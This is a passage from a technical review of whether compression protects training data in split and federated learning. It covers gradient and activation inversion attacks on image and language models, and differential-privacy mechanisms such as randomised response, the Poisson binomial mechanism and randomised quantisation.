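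Another attack, UnSplit, searches for the client's weights and the input together. Against projected digits it returned black images, with an error 27% above the uncompressed one at every compression ratio and compaction strength. At a deeper cut, models that had collapsed to chance accuracy got the same score as working ones. Because these scores did not change with the message, they are evidence about the attack rather than about how much the message reveals.

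Compaction can also prevent the model from learning. In a check with five more random matrices at λ = 0.1, two of the five models collapsed to about 10% accuracy on each of the two datasets. When each client kept its own layers, strong compaction could cut accuracy by half or more.

### Codebooks

Vector quantisation shortens messages by giving the client and server a shared codebook of $K$ vectors. The client sends only the index of the vector closest to its activations, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits. Madill (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Distributed Machine Learning*, uses a version without a stored codebook. A small network reduces the activations to a few numbers, and the client rounds each one to a fixed set of values, such as ±1. With ±1, ten numbers give 1,024 possible codes.

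The number of bits limits what such a code can reveal, but the training works against privacy. One term of Madill's loss rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations on the server, and another encourages even use of all the codes, so that each bit carries as much information as possible. Madill presents the method as a way to save bandwidth and proposes a separate masking technique for privacy. The bit count is therefore the only evidence that vector-quantised activations protect the data.

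### The designs side by side

| Design | Sent per CIFAR-10 picture | Accuracy (uncompressed) | Reconstruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues, one binary layer | Probably 65,536 bits | 83.6% (83.8%) | Feature maps scored as pictures, no decoder |
| Qiu and colleagues, 4-bit codes | 8 bits from two parties | 70.8% (76.2%) | Search towards class codes, nothing recognisable |
| Qiu and colleagues, 32-bit codes | 64 bits from two parties | 76.1% (76.2%) | None reported at this length |
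| Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 8× | 512 numbers, 16,384 bits | 83.5% (87.2%) | SDAR error 0.030, against 0.023 uncompressed |
| Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 32× | 128 numbers, 4,096 bits | 82.7% (87.2%) | SDAR error 0.038, against 0.022 uncompressed |

The rows are not directly comparable. The networks differ, each HashVFL party sees only half of each image, and the LightSplit accuracies come from a ResNet-18, while the attacks ran on a ResNet-20 with the same number of activations. Each SDAR error is the lower of two level-7 results, one with labels and one without.

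The methods with shorter messages also run more layers on the client. Pham and colleagues' client runs one layer, LightSplit's runs a few, and a HashVFL party runs an entire ResNet before it hashes. Moving the cut deeper reduces leakage by itself, so the cleanest evidence that message length matters is the width experiment by Zhu, Luo and colleagues, which kept the depth fixed.

When there are ten classes and training pulls the codes for each class towards a single four-bit value, a HashVFL party in effect sends its own guess at the class. The code hides the picture well because the party has already done most of the classifying, but it reveals the class almost by design. If a hospital sends codes of X-rays, the class may be the diagnosis.

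## Does compression protect text when a language model is trained across several parties?

Most of the attacks so far recovered pictures, and a coarser message usually produced a blurrier copy. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of around 50,000, and an attacker either picks the right token or doesn't. Compression therefore protects a token only if it distorts the message enough to make a different token look more likely.

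### Choosing from a fixed list

Suppose that the example vector (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, −0.05) is the embedding of a token, and that the only other candidate has the embedding (0.2, 0.5, −0.3, 0.1). After uniform 2-bit quantisation, the attacker receives (0.51, −0.17, 0.17, −0.17). Its squared distance is 0.04 from the right embedding and 0.84 from the wrong one, so the attacker picks the right token and the rounding error disappears. Signs alone would also be enough here, since (1, −1, 1, −1) has a cosine of 0.77 with the right embedding and −0.56 with the other. In general, the nearest candidate is certain to be the right one if

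$$\|Q(a)-a\| \;<\; \tfrac12 \min_{a'\neq a}\|a'-a\| ,$$

where $a$ is the exact vector, $Q(a)$ is its compressed version and $a'$ runs over the vectors of the other candidates.

A real vocabulary has far more candidates, but the vectors are also much longer. GPT-2 produces 768 activations per token, or 768 bits at one bit each, while picking one token out of 50,000 takes about 16 bits. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a small error in a layer's activations blurs the input an attacker infers. It finds that many commonly used activation layers have regions where the blurring is slight, which makes them easier to invert.

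Training a language model can also expose text without the attacker having to search for it. A model that learns to predict the next token uses the text itself, shifted by one place, as its labels. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that a client that reveals its labels therefore reveals its text. Clients in ordinary split learning usually send their labels, and compressing the activations then does nothing to protect the text.

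In federated learning, McMahan and colleagues found that gradients reveal which words are in a batch, and this leak also survives compression. A token that doesn't occur in the batch has a row of zeros in the embedding layer's gradient, unless the model also uses the embedding weights to produce its output. Pruning keeps those zeros. If a one-bit quantiser sends zero as +1, an absent token's row is all +1, while the row of a token that occurs mixes +1 and −1. Either way, the server can list the words in the batch. Clients can close this leak by freezing the embedding layer, as they often do when fine-tuning.

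### Words recovered from gradient signs

In 2022 Wu and colleagues tested their learned attack, a network trained to turn compressed gradients back into data, on two language tasks with the embedding layer frozen. In the first, BERT judged whether sentences from the CoLA collection were grammatical. In the second, a three-layer model with 1.1 million trainable parameters predicted the next token in 16-token passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each gradient came from a single text. They compared their attack with TAG, a 2021 attack that searches for data whose gradients match the observed ones. The table shows the share of tokens each attack recovered in the right position.

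| Task | Attack | No compression | Signs | 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | TAG | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| CoLA | Wu and colleagues | 62% | 64% | 59% |
| CoLA | Wu and colleagues, word frequencies only | 52% | 51% | 39% |
| WikiText | TAG | 74% | 100% | 34% |
| WikiText | Wu and colleagues | 90% | 71% | 71% |
| WikiText | Wu and colleagues, word frequencies only | 91% | 88% | 86% |

On CoLA, compression made almost no difference to the learned attack. From the signs, the attack reconstructed a sentence about weights and a pulley as "the weights boys the rope stretched over the pulley", with two words wrong. The reconstructions also include start, end and padding markers, which are easy to guess. If these count towards the 64% accuracy, that figure overstates how many real words the attack recovered.

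TAG recovered every WikiText token from the gradient signs but only 74% from the exact gradients. Wu and colleagues found this suspicious and checked it. They had adapted TAG to signs by giving it the same penalty for wrong signs as the image searches. Their explanation is that this penalty happened to suit the task better than the objective designed for exact gradients. With the same penalty, TAG recovered under 2% of tokens on CoLA, so the search is very sensitive to its objective.

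Exact gradients leak at least as much as their signs, but in this result one bit per entry was enough to determine these passages completely. This is less surprising given that 16 tokens take about 250 bits and the client sent 1.1 million.

The recovery rates were higher on WikiText than on CoLA, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the labels being the input text.

The attack needs very little auxiliary data for text, and a table of word frequencies may be enough. In the rows marked "word frequencies only", Wu and colleagues trained the inverting network on random strings of words, drawn independently according to how common each word is. On WikiText, this worked better than training on real passages, perhaps because the network had to recover every token from the gradient and couldn't infer it from neighbouring tokens. With images, the attack did badly without auxiliary pictures of the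 right classes.

### A language model cut in two

A split-learning client sends a separate vector of activations for every token. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much text an observer can recover from these activations, and how much more from the gradients the server returns. They cut the twelve-layer GPT-2 after its third or sixth layer. For each set-up they trained ten models on 128 short documents and then tried to reconstruct 256 others, each 32 tokens long.

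The attacker only watches the traffic. It never sees the labels or the server's layers, but it has 32 public documents and a copy of the client's layers, either the weights that anyone can download or the ones the client ended up with after training. It works as follows:

1. It runs the public documents through its copy and fits a linear map from activations back to token embeddings.
2. For each position in the private document, it applies the map and lists the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings.
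3. If it can see the gradients, it replaces half of that list. The gradient at one position depends on the token that comes next, so it suggests candidates for the next position.
4. It builds the text from left to right, computes the activations that each candidate would produce, and keeps the two partial texts that match best.

The table shows token recovery under different versions of the gradient.

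| What the attacker sees | Cut after layer 3, public weights | Cut after layer 3, trained weights | Cut after layer 6, public weights | Cut after layer 6, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations only | 97.4% | 97.8% | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| Activations and exact gradient | 98.3% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Activations and 8-bit gradient | 98.3% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Activations and 4-bit gradient | 97.9% | 98.3% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
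| Activations and another document's gradient | 97.3% | 97.6% | 93.9% | 94.5% |

The last row is a control that uses another document's gradient, which contains nothing about the private text and slightly hurts the attack by filling half the list with useless candidates. The attacker still recovered about 94% of the tokens with a cut after layer 6, so nearly all the leakage comes from the activations alone. The control also shows that the gain of about three points from the right gradient comes from information about the text. Rounding that gradient to 4 bits removed only about a third of the gain.

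Politis and Pappas rounded the attacker's copy of the gradient but left the activations exact, so the table shows that a client would gain little protection by compressing only the returned gradients.

With the model cut after layer 6 and public weights, the attacker reconstructed 13.7% of the documents perfectly from activations alone and 37.8% when it also had the gradients. Most of this jump follows from the rise in per-token accuracy from 94.2% to 97.4%. If errors were independent, those rates would give 0.942³² ≈ 15% and 0.974³² ≈ 43% perfect documents. The first token, which has no earlier gradient to help recover it, was wrong nearly half the time, often only because of a leading space. First-token mistakes make up more than half of the remaining errors.

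### Secret mixup and replica-median

Politis and Pappas also tested two defences that do not use compression. Secret mixup sends a blend of 75% of the true activation and 25% of a decoy, a real activation from earlier training data. If the decoy for the example vector is (−0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.3), the client sends (0.4, −0.125, 0.075, 0.0375). The cosine between this and the true vector is still 0.97, and the attacker unsurprisingly recovered 83–91% of tokens, though it reconstructed at most 1.5% of documents perfectly. The defence reduced recovery of people's and other names from 67–97% to 48–66%, but the attacker still recovered 94–96.5% of numbers. That would be poor protection for a medical or financial record. The defence also raised perplexity by 27–32%.

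An attacker who knows about the blending could recover more tokens, for instance by searching for the token and the decoy together. Politis and Pappas tested the defended model with the same attacks they used on the undefended one, and they describe the recovery rates as a minimum.

Replica-median protects training from tampering but does not stop the text from being read. The client sends its activations to three copies of the server's layers and takes the median of their outputs, so the result stays correct if one copy is malicious. Token recovery changed by less than a point, though the rate of perfect reconstructions fell by up to 7.7 points. Perplexity rose from 36.05 to at most 36.62.

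Decoys can fail completely if the server can identify them from the returned gradients. In an earlier study by Politis and Pappas, *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026), the client hid real rows of activations among fake ones. The loss ignored the fake rows, so their gradients were exactly zero, and the server could pick out the real rows in all 4,096 messages checked in every run. Compressing the gradients would not help, because rounding turns a row of zeros into a row of identical values. Secret mixup avoids this problem because every row contains some real text.

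### Rounding the activations during training

In another experiment, Politis and Pappas compressed both the activations and the gradients throughout training. The server trained two, four or six consecutive layers of GPT-2, starting at different depths. One scheme rounded both to 8 bits. The other rounded both to 4 bits, clipped the gradients and added noise to them. The attack was simpler than before because it used the linear map and picked the nearest token, without checking candidates against the activations. The table shows the tokens recovered beyond what the attacker would get by always guessing the most common token, and the increase in loss compared with training the whole model on the client.

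| Scheme | First layer trained by the server (counting from 0) | Extra tokens recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0 or 1 | 91 to 92 points | 0.13 to 0.53 |
| 8 bits | 2 | 69 points | 1.08 to 1.37 |
| 8 bits | 3 | 2 points | 3.98 to 4.24 |
| 4 bits, clipping and noise | 0 to 3 | None | 4.14 to 5.14 |

Compression protected the text from this attack only when it also made the model unusable. An increase of 4 in the loss multiplies perplexity by about 55. The damage likely occurs because activations in language models often include a few values far larger than the rest. A quantiser with a single scale fails on such data, as probably happened with Zhu and colleagues' 8-bit gradients in 2019.

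A quantiser with separate scales for small groups of activations, such as *TAH-QUANT*, can keep the model working. Politis and Pappas did not attack a quantiser of this kind, but if it preserves the information the server's layers need, it probably also preserves enough to tell tokens apart.

Attacks on trained models show the same pattern. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether users' prompts could be recovered from the activations passed between parties who each run some of a model's layers. With 8-bit quantisation, the attack still recovered prompts with high accuracy. Using 4 bits reduced the accuracy significantly, but also badly damaged the text that the model generated.

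### Why one study found almost no leakage

In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yao and Li found instead that an honest-but-curious server usually cannot reconstruct the text, even from uncompressed activations. They tested six models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, with the first transformer layer on the client. Their attack recovered 83% of GPT-2's tokens in the first training step and 12–44% for the other models. From the second step onward, it recovered 0.4% for GPT-2 and at most 3% for the others. They recommend that clients train on public data for the first step and then switch to private data.

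The studies differ mainly in the attack. Yao and Li adapted UnSplit, which searches for the client's weights and input together, and their version looks up the nearest tokens only at the end. With 1,024 tokens of 768 numbers each, it has to get about 786,000 values right at once. Politis and Pappas's attack chooses the token at one position at a time from a short list, so it uses the finite vocabulary throughout. When Yao and Li shortened the inputs to 128 tokens, their attack recovered over 80% of the tokens in the second step, but at 256 tokens it recovered less than 1%.

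Outdated weights probably do not explain the collapse. Yao and Li's server has the public weights but not the updated ones. However, Yao and Li trained with a step size of 0.000005, and their optimiser moves each weight by roughly that amount per step, so the public copy was still almost exact in the second step. Politis and Pappas's attacker recovered 94% of tokens using public weights after 128 training documents.

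Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, mattered more. With dropout turned off, Yao and Li's attack recovered over 80% of GPT-2's tokens in the second step. Clients normally turn dropout off after training, so it would not protect the prompts they send to the finished model.

They also credit layer normalisation, arguing that the server doesn't know the mean and variance of the private data. This explanation is doubtful, because standard layer normalisation recomputes both from each input, and the server's copy would do the same.

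Yao and Li excluded decoders because they argued that a server would need data similar to the private text, and that an attacker with such data would already have breached the client's privacy. This assumption is too strong for ordinary language. Politis and Pappas needed 32 public documents, although these came from the same collection as the private ones. Wu and colleagues' gradient attack worked with word frequencies.

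The two studies also judge success differently. Yao and Li count a reconstruction with about 12% of the tokens correct as harmless, yet their example at that level contains the phrase "Oerlikon light AA guns" from the original. Politis and Pappas tested only short passages on small models. Their results show that GPT-2's activations contain the text, but not how well the attack would work on long documents or models with billions of parameters.

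### Fine-tuning with small adapters

Clients often fine-tune a large model by training a few extra parameters and freezing the rest. The most common method, LoRA, adds the product $AB$ of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix $W$. With a width of 768 and a rank of 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 12,288 entries, 1/48 as many as $W$. A federated client then uploads updates only for $A$ and $B$.

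The smaller update hides some of the text. As with pictures, the weight gradient for each output of a fully connected layer is a weighted sum of the inputs, here the token embeddings. When the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has entries, these sums usually span a small subspace that contains the embeddings. DAGER, an attack from 2024, checks which tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings in that subspace. With LoRA, the gradient's rank can't exceed the adapter's, so the subspace may be too small to contain all the embeddings.

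*FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) combined the subspace test with gradient matching and added a penalty for the directions that the small update leaves undetermined. The attack orders the recovered tokens by filling one position at a time with the token whose gradient best matches the client's. The tests used batches of four CoLA sentences, with versions of LoRA and of another adapter method designed for federated learning. The scores are ROUGE-1, the overlap in words regardless of order, and ROUGE-2, the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words.

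| Model | Full fine-tuning | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92 and 90 | 73 and 42 | 50 and 31 |
| GPT-2 | 94 and 91 | 62 and 40 | 46 and 33 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 97 and 93 | 56 and 36 | 41 and 30 |

Adapters reduced the leakage substantially, but the attacker still recovered 41–73% of the words and about a third of the word pairs. Larger batches also help. With GPT-2 and full fine-tuning, ROUGE-1 on CoLA fell from 93 for batches of 16 sentences to 33 for batches of 128. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that LoRA alone does not prevent leakage from image models, in a test where the server also had clients train positional embeddings.

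Meerza and colleagues mainly tested noise and clipping as defences, not compression. Sending only the signs of the gradient would disrupt the subspace test, because a matrix of signs generally has a much higher rank than the original gradient. But the message would still be long enough to identify the text, since one binarised pair of rank-8 matrices has 12,288 bits and four sentences of ten tokens need about 640.

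Adapters offer no such benefit in split learning, because the client sends as many activations as it would without them. They may make the attack easier, since most of the client's layers stay identical to the public weights. In Yao and Li's experiments with GPT-2, the attack in the second step recovered 11.7% of tokens when the client used LoRA and 0.4% when it trained all its weights.

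## When does compression come with a proof of privacy?

All the evidence so far comes from attacks, and an attack that fails now may succeed once someone improves it. A proof of privacy has to hold against every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the compressor. Such proofs usually establish differential privacy, which requires randomness that the attacker can't predict. Plain signs, top-$k$ and ordinary rounding are deterministic, so they can't provide differential privacy on their own.

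### What differential privacy promises

A randomised procedure $\mathcal M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

Replacing a dataset with a neighbouring one multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. This factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

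The privacy guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. In *Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and colleagues, 2020), neighbours can differ in one record. In *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning* (Chen, Özgür and Kairouz, 2022), they can differ in everything that one user contributed, which protects more. A split-learning client sends a separate message for each example, so any two examples are neighbours, and it must be hard for the server to tell which of the two a message came from.

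Processing a private message without looking at the data again never weakens the privacy guarantee, so a client can add noise to a gradient and then take signs. Repeated releases do weaken it because the privacy budgets add up, so 100 messages with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 10 (Farokhi 2020, *Gradient Sparsification Can Improve Performance of Differentially-Private Convex Machine Learning*). Much of this literature uses a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which bounds an average of the probability ratio instead of its worst value. It gives smaller totals over many rounds, and standard formulas convert the result back to ε and δ.

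### Signs without noise

Suppose one example produces an activation of 0.1 and another produces −0.1. A client that sends signs will send +1 for one and −1 for the other, every time. If $S$ contains only +1, the definition requires

$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\delta ,$$

so δ must be 1, and a δ of 1 allows anything. The same argument applies to every deterministic compressor, including top-$k$, uniform quantisation and hash codes. The only way out is a compressor that gives the same output for every pair of neighbours, and such a message contains no information at all.

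Pham and colleagues nevertheless claimed that binarisation alone satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = e^{-\varepsilon/2}$, or about 0.00005 at ε = 20. They start from a client that adds Laplace noise of scale $2/\varepsilon$ to each sign and takes the sign again, which satisfies the definition for a single sign. With probability $1-e^{-\varepsilon/2}$ the noise is smaller than 1 in magnitude and leaves the sign unchanged, and they conclude that the plain sign must be private with that probability.

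This gets the argument backwards, because the noisy version is private only thanks to the occasions when the noise does flip the sign. The correct calculation also starts from how close the two versions are. The noise flips a sign with probability $\tfrac12 e^{-\varepsilon/2}$, since it has to be large and point the right way. Replacing the noisy sign with the plain one can therefore change each probability in the definition by that much, and the one on the right-hand side is multiplied by $e^\varepsilon$:

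$$\delta = \tfrac12 e^{-\varepsilon/2}\,(1+e^{\varepsilon}) = \tfrac12\left(e^{-\varepsilon/2}+e^{\varepsilon/2}\right) \ge 1 .$$

At ε = 20 this is about 11,000. The argument can never produce a δ below 1, as the direct test already showed.

### Flipping signs at random

A client can make signs private by lying occasionally. In randomised response, which began as a method for asking survey questions about sensitive subjects, the client sends the true sign with probability $p$ and otherwise sends +1 or −1 at random. With $p = 0.5$, the server receives the true sign 75% of the time and the wrong one 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so

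$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{1+p}{1-p} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10 .$$

Pham and colleagues give this formula but print 1.04 for the case of $p=0.5$.

They tested three ways of adding noise to the binary client on MNIST, and randomised response reduced accuracy the least, probably because it flips fewer signs. At ε = 4, the formulas give a flip rate of 1.8% for randomised response and 6.8% for adding Laplace noise to the sign and taking the sign again. Laplace noise is designed for continuous values, so it adds more randomness than necessary when there are only two.

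However, this ε covers only one sign. The binary client probably sends 65,536 signs for a CIFAR-10 picture, and a different picture could change all of them, so basic composition gives a total ε of 65,536 × 1.10, or about 72,000. The factor $e^{72{,}000}$ has more than 31,000 digits. Tighter accounting only about halves the total, to around 36,000. With probability 0.75, a sign is three times as likely under the true picture as under the alternative, and otherwise the ratio is reversed, so each sign adds 0.55 to ε on average. The client also sends a new message about the same picture in every pass over the data, and Pham and colleagues trained for 400 passes.

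To bring the total privacy loss for one message down to ε = 8 by basic composition, the client would have to keep each true sign with probability about 0.00006. On average, it would send four true signs and 65,532 random signs.

These totals are worst-case bounds, and bounds this weak don't prove that the picture leaks, but information theory suggests that it could. A channel that flips a quarter of its bits can still carry 0.19 bits per sign, or about 12,400 bits for the whole message. An exact copy of a CIFAR-10 image takes about 9,000 bits.

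### Hiding one client in a sum

Composition over thousands of entries is wasteful if one person's data can't change all of them by much. The Gaussian mechanism uses this. Its noise depends on the sensitivity of the message, the largest distance between the vectors that two neighbouring datasets can produce:

$$\Delta_2 = \max_{D,D'}\|f(D)-f(D')\|_2 .$$

The client clips each gradient, shrinking it if its norm exceeds a bound $C$, to limit the $L_2$ sensitivity $\Delta_2$. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\Delta_2$ to every entry, so the privacy guarantee depends on $\sigma$ and not on the number of entries.

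The number of entries $d$ still affects accuracy, because the noise vector has a norm of about $\sigma C\sqrt d$, while the clipped gradient has a norm of at most $C$. In the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters, $\sqrt d$ is about 1,290, so at σ = 1 the noise is at least about 1,290 times as long as one clipped gradient. Training works only if the server sums many gradients for each noise vector.

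Clipping does not help a binary split-learning client. If two pictures can differ in all 65,536 signs, the sensitivity is $2\sqrt{65{,}536} = 512$, and with a noise multiplier of σ = 1, each ±1 value gets noise with a standard deviation of 512.

In federated learning the server needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation can ensure that it sees only the sum, using a cryptographic protocol in which clients add masks to their messages that cancel when the server adds them up. If the sum needs noise of a certain variance, each of $n$ clients can add noise with $1/n$ of that variance. Chen and colleagues point out that the clients then don't have to trust the server fully, but the server does have to run the protocol faithfully. Without secure aggregation, each message needs enough noise to be private by itself, which is a stronger guarantee but reduces accuracy far more. In split learning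 a sum wouldn't be enough, because the server has to process each row of activations separately.

The masks work on whole numbers modulo some number $M$, so the noise has to consist of whole numbers too. cpSGD, from 2018, quantises the gradient and adds binomial noise, which is distributed like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The distributed discrete Gaussian, from 2021, uses a bell-shaped distribution over the whole numbers. Chen and colleagues point out that cpSGD has no Rényi guarantee, so its privacy accounting over many rounds is looser. They also note that discrete Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a sum can wrap around, which biases the average. With $M=16$, for example, 14 plus 5 comes out as 3. In both schemes, stronger privacy requires more noise, which makes the numbers larger, so they take more bits.

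### Quantisers that are random by design

Random rounding, as in QSGD, already adds noise, but this noise does not give differential privacy. If the levels are −1 and 1, an entry of exactly 1 always stays 1, and an entry of exactly −1 always stays −1. The output therefore distinguishes these two entries with certainty, so δ must again be 1.

Chen and colleagues' Poisson binomial mechanism repairs this by keeping every probability away from 0 and 1. For an entry $x$ between $-c$ and $c$, the client computes

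$$p = \frac12+\frac{\theta}{c}\,x, \qquad 0<\theta\le\tfrac14,$$

tosses a coin $m$ times that lands heads with probability $p$, and sends the number of heads, $Z$. The server adds up the counts and estimates the average entry as $\frac{c}{mn\theta}\left(\sum Z - \frac{mn}{2}\right)$, which is correct on average. With $c=1$, $\theta=\tfrac14$ and $m=1$, the probabilities of heads for the example vector (0.6, −0.3, 0.1, −0.05) are 0.65, 0.425, 0.525 and 0.4875. An entry of 1 gives heads 75% of the time and an entry of −1 gives heads 25% of the time, exactly as in randomised response with $p=0.5$, so ε is again ln 3 per entry.

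For whole updates, the clients first spread each update evenly over its entries with an invertible transform. If $c$ now stands for the bound on the norm of a client's update, the squared error of the average of $n$ clients' updates is, apart from constants and a factor that depends on δ,

$$\frac{c^2 d}{n^2\varepsilon^2} .$$

This matches the error of ordinary Gaussian noise added by a trusted server. For the digit network at ε = 1 in a single round, the error is about 1.7$c^2$ with 1,000 clients and 0.017$c^2$ with 10,000. The true average has a squared norm of at most $c^2$, so 1,000 clients are too few and 10,000 may be enough.

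When ε is small, one random bit per entry is enough, and the number of bits needed falls as privacy gets stronger. But secure aggregation needs enough bits per entry to hold the sum across clients. With 1,000 clients the sum ranges from 0 to 1,000, so each entry takes 10 bits instead of one, and with 10,000 clients it takes 14. This cuts the 32-fold saving from binarisation to about 3-fold and 2-fold respectively.

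Youn, Ziani and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, make the levels themselves random. Their randomised quantisation mechanism handles each entry $x$ of a clipped gradient as follows:

1. The client widens the range from $[-c,c]$ to $[-(c+\Delta),\,c+\Delta]$ and places $m$ evenly spaced levels on it. Without the extra $\Delta$, an entry of $c$ would always become the top level.
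2. It keeps the two end levels and keeps each of the others with probability $q$.
3. It finds the nearest remaining level on each side of $x$ and rounds to one of them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to $x$.
4. It sends the index of the chosen level through secure aggregation.
5. The server receives only the sum $z$ of the indices from $n$ clients and estimates the average entry as $-(c+\Delta)+\frac{2z(c+\Delta)}{n(m-1)}$.

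With $c=1$, $\Delta=1$, $m=5$ and $q=0.5$, the levels are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the client drops −1 and 1, it rounds an entry of 0.6 to 2 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7. The server doesn't learn which levels the client dropped, so the privacy guarantee depends on the output probabilities averaged over all possible choices. An entry of 1 produces the output 1 with probability 1/2, and an entry of −1 produces it with probability 1/24. The ratio of these probabilities is 12, the largest for any output, so ε is ln 12, or 2.48.

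The table gives exact values of ε for one entry between −1 and 1 sent by one client, and the variance the quantiser adds when the entry is 1.

| Quantiser | Levels | ε per entry | Variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rounding to −1 or 1 | 2 | No limit | 0 |
| Poisson binomial, one toss, θ = ¼ | 2 | 1.10 | 3 |
| Poisson binomial, three tosses, θ = ¼ | 4 | 3.30 | 1 |
| Randomised quantisation, Δ = 1, q = ½ | 5 | 2.48 | 0.88 |
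| Randomised quantisation, Δ = 3, q = ½ | 5 | 1.24 | 5 |

Randomised quantisation is more private and more accurate than three coin tosses when Δ = 1, but less private and less accurate than a single toss when Δ = 3. These settings keep the arithmetic easy and are not tuned. Youn and colleagues tuned Δ and $q$ for a fixed number of levels and report stronger Rényi guarantees and higher model accuracy than the Poisson binomial mechanism. Their guarantee also covers one entry at a time, so the total privacy loss grows with the length of the gradient.

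Neither mechanism would do much for a split-learning client, because the server sees every row. Delta, a 2024 system for private training, avoids this problem by keeping the most sensitive part of the activations in a protected environment and sending the untrusted server only a noisy, binarised residual. Binarising the residual after adding noise does not weaken the privacy guarantee. If the residual's norm is a tenth of the full activations' norm, the same guarantee needs a tenth as much noise. The proof covers only the residual, and protection for the rest of the activations depends on the protected environment being secure.

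### When dropping entries helps

Sparsification throws away information, so in ordinary training it can only slow learning. In private training it also reduces the noise, because the client doesn't need to add noise to an entry it never sends.

Zhu and Blaschko (2021), in *Improving Differentially Private SGD via Randomly Sparsified Gradients*, set a random fraction $r$ of the entries to zero before clipping. The example vector has a norm of 0.68, so clipping it to 0.34 gives (0.3, −0.15, 0.05, −0.025). If the client first drops the first and third entries, clipping leaves the result, (0, −0.3, 0, −0.05), unchanged. The remaining entries are twice as large as with clipping alone, and the noise vector is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt2$ because only two of the four entries receive noise.

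In Zhu and Blaschko's bound on convergence, dropping a fraction $r$ of the gradient's entries multiplies the noise term by $(1-r)/\kappa$ and everything else by $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is between $1-r$ and 1. The noise term shrinks while the others grow, so dropping entries helps only when noise dominates. They also proved that the gain disappears without clipping or without noise, and their experiments were consistent with this. The choice of entries must not depend on the data, because choosing the largest ones reveals something about the gradient and so uses up some of the privacy budget.

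| Dataset | Network | ε | Accuracy, all entries | Accuracy, random sparsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 550,000 parameters | 3 | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 550,000 parameters | 1 | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 187,000 parameters, handcrafted features | 3 | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 187,000 parameters, handcrafted features | 1 | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| SVHN | 550,000 parameters | 3 | 83.4% | 84.5% |
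| SVHN | 550,000 parameters | 1 | 76.0% | 79.1% |

The gain is largest for the bigger network and the smaller ε, where there is most noise to remove. It's small next to the accuracy lost to privacy, since Pham and colleagues' small network reached 83.8% on CIFAR-10 without privacy protection. The fraction of dropped entries rose steadily during training to 50%, 70% or 90%, so the average was half the final value. A 32-bit gradient of the larger network takes 2.2 MB, and these rates would reduce it to between 1.2 and 1.65 MB on average.

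Farokhi proved a similar result for convex problems, in which the client sends the largest $\kappa$ of $n$ entries after compressing them with a random matrix and adding noise. The bound on the final loss has two parts, of order

$$\sqrt{n-\kappa}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\kappa^2\log(n/\kappa)}{\varepsilon} .$$

Sending fewer entries helps when ε is small, because the noise term dominates, but it may not help when ε is large and the loss from dropping entries dominates. The noise term for the full gradient is of order $n/\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, sparsification reduces this term in the digit network only if the client keeps fewer than about 450 of the 1.66 million entries.

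Kerkouche and colleagues have each client apply the first $m$ rows of a cosine transform to its update, which keeps the low frequencies, and then add its share of Gaussian noise. The transform is linear, so the compressed updates add up to the compressed sum, and secure aggregation works unchanged. The server then searches for a sparse vector that fits the noisy total. On the records of 1.2 million US hospital patients and on Fashion-MNIST, this method cut communication by more than 60% and produced more accurate models, compared with private training without compression. Taking signs and selecting the top-$k$ entries are not linear operations. For example, the sign of a sum depends on more than the signs of its parts.

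Sparsification also makes noisy gradients harder to invert. In Zhu and Blaschko's simplest model, the private input is a single number $x$, and each gradient entry is a known coefficient $k_i$ times $x$, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the client sends only the entries in a set $K$, the best least-squares estimate of $x$ has an expected squared error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_{i\in K}k_i^2} .$$

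Suppose the coefficients are the entries of the example vector and $\sigma^2$ is 0.01. The error is 0.02 if the client sends all four entries, 0.03 if it sends the first and third, and 0.8 if it sends only the last two. Without noise, the error is zero in all three cases, because the attacker can divide any one surviving entry by its coefficient. In this model, sparsification increases the error that noise causes, but gives no protection without noise.

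### Limits on reconstructing an input from activations

Differential privacy suits activations badly even when the message is short. It requires any two inputs to look nearly alike to the server, and the server's job is to tell them apart. For ten equally common classes, the definition with δ = 0 limits the accuracy of any prediction from one message to

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+9},$$

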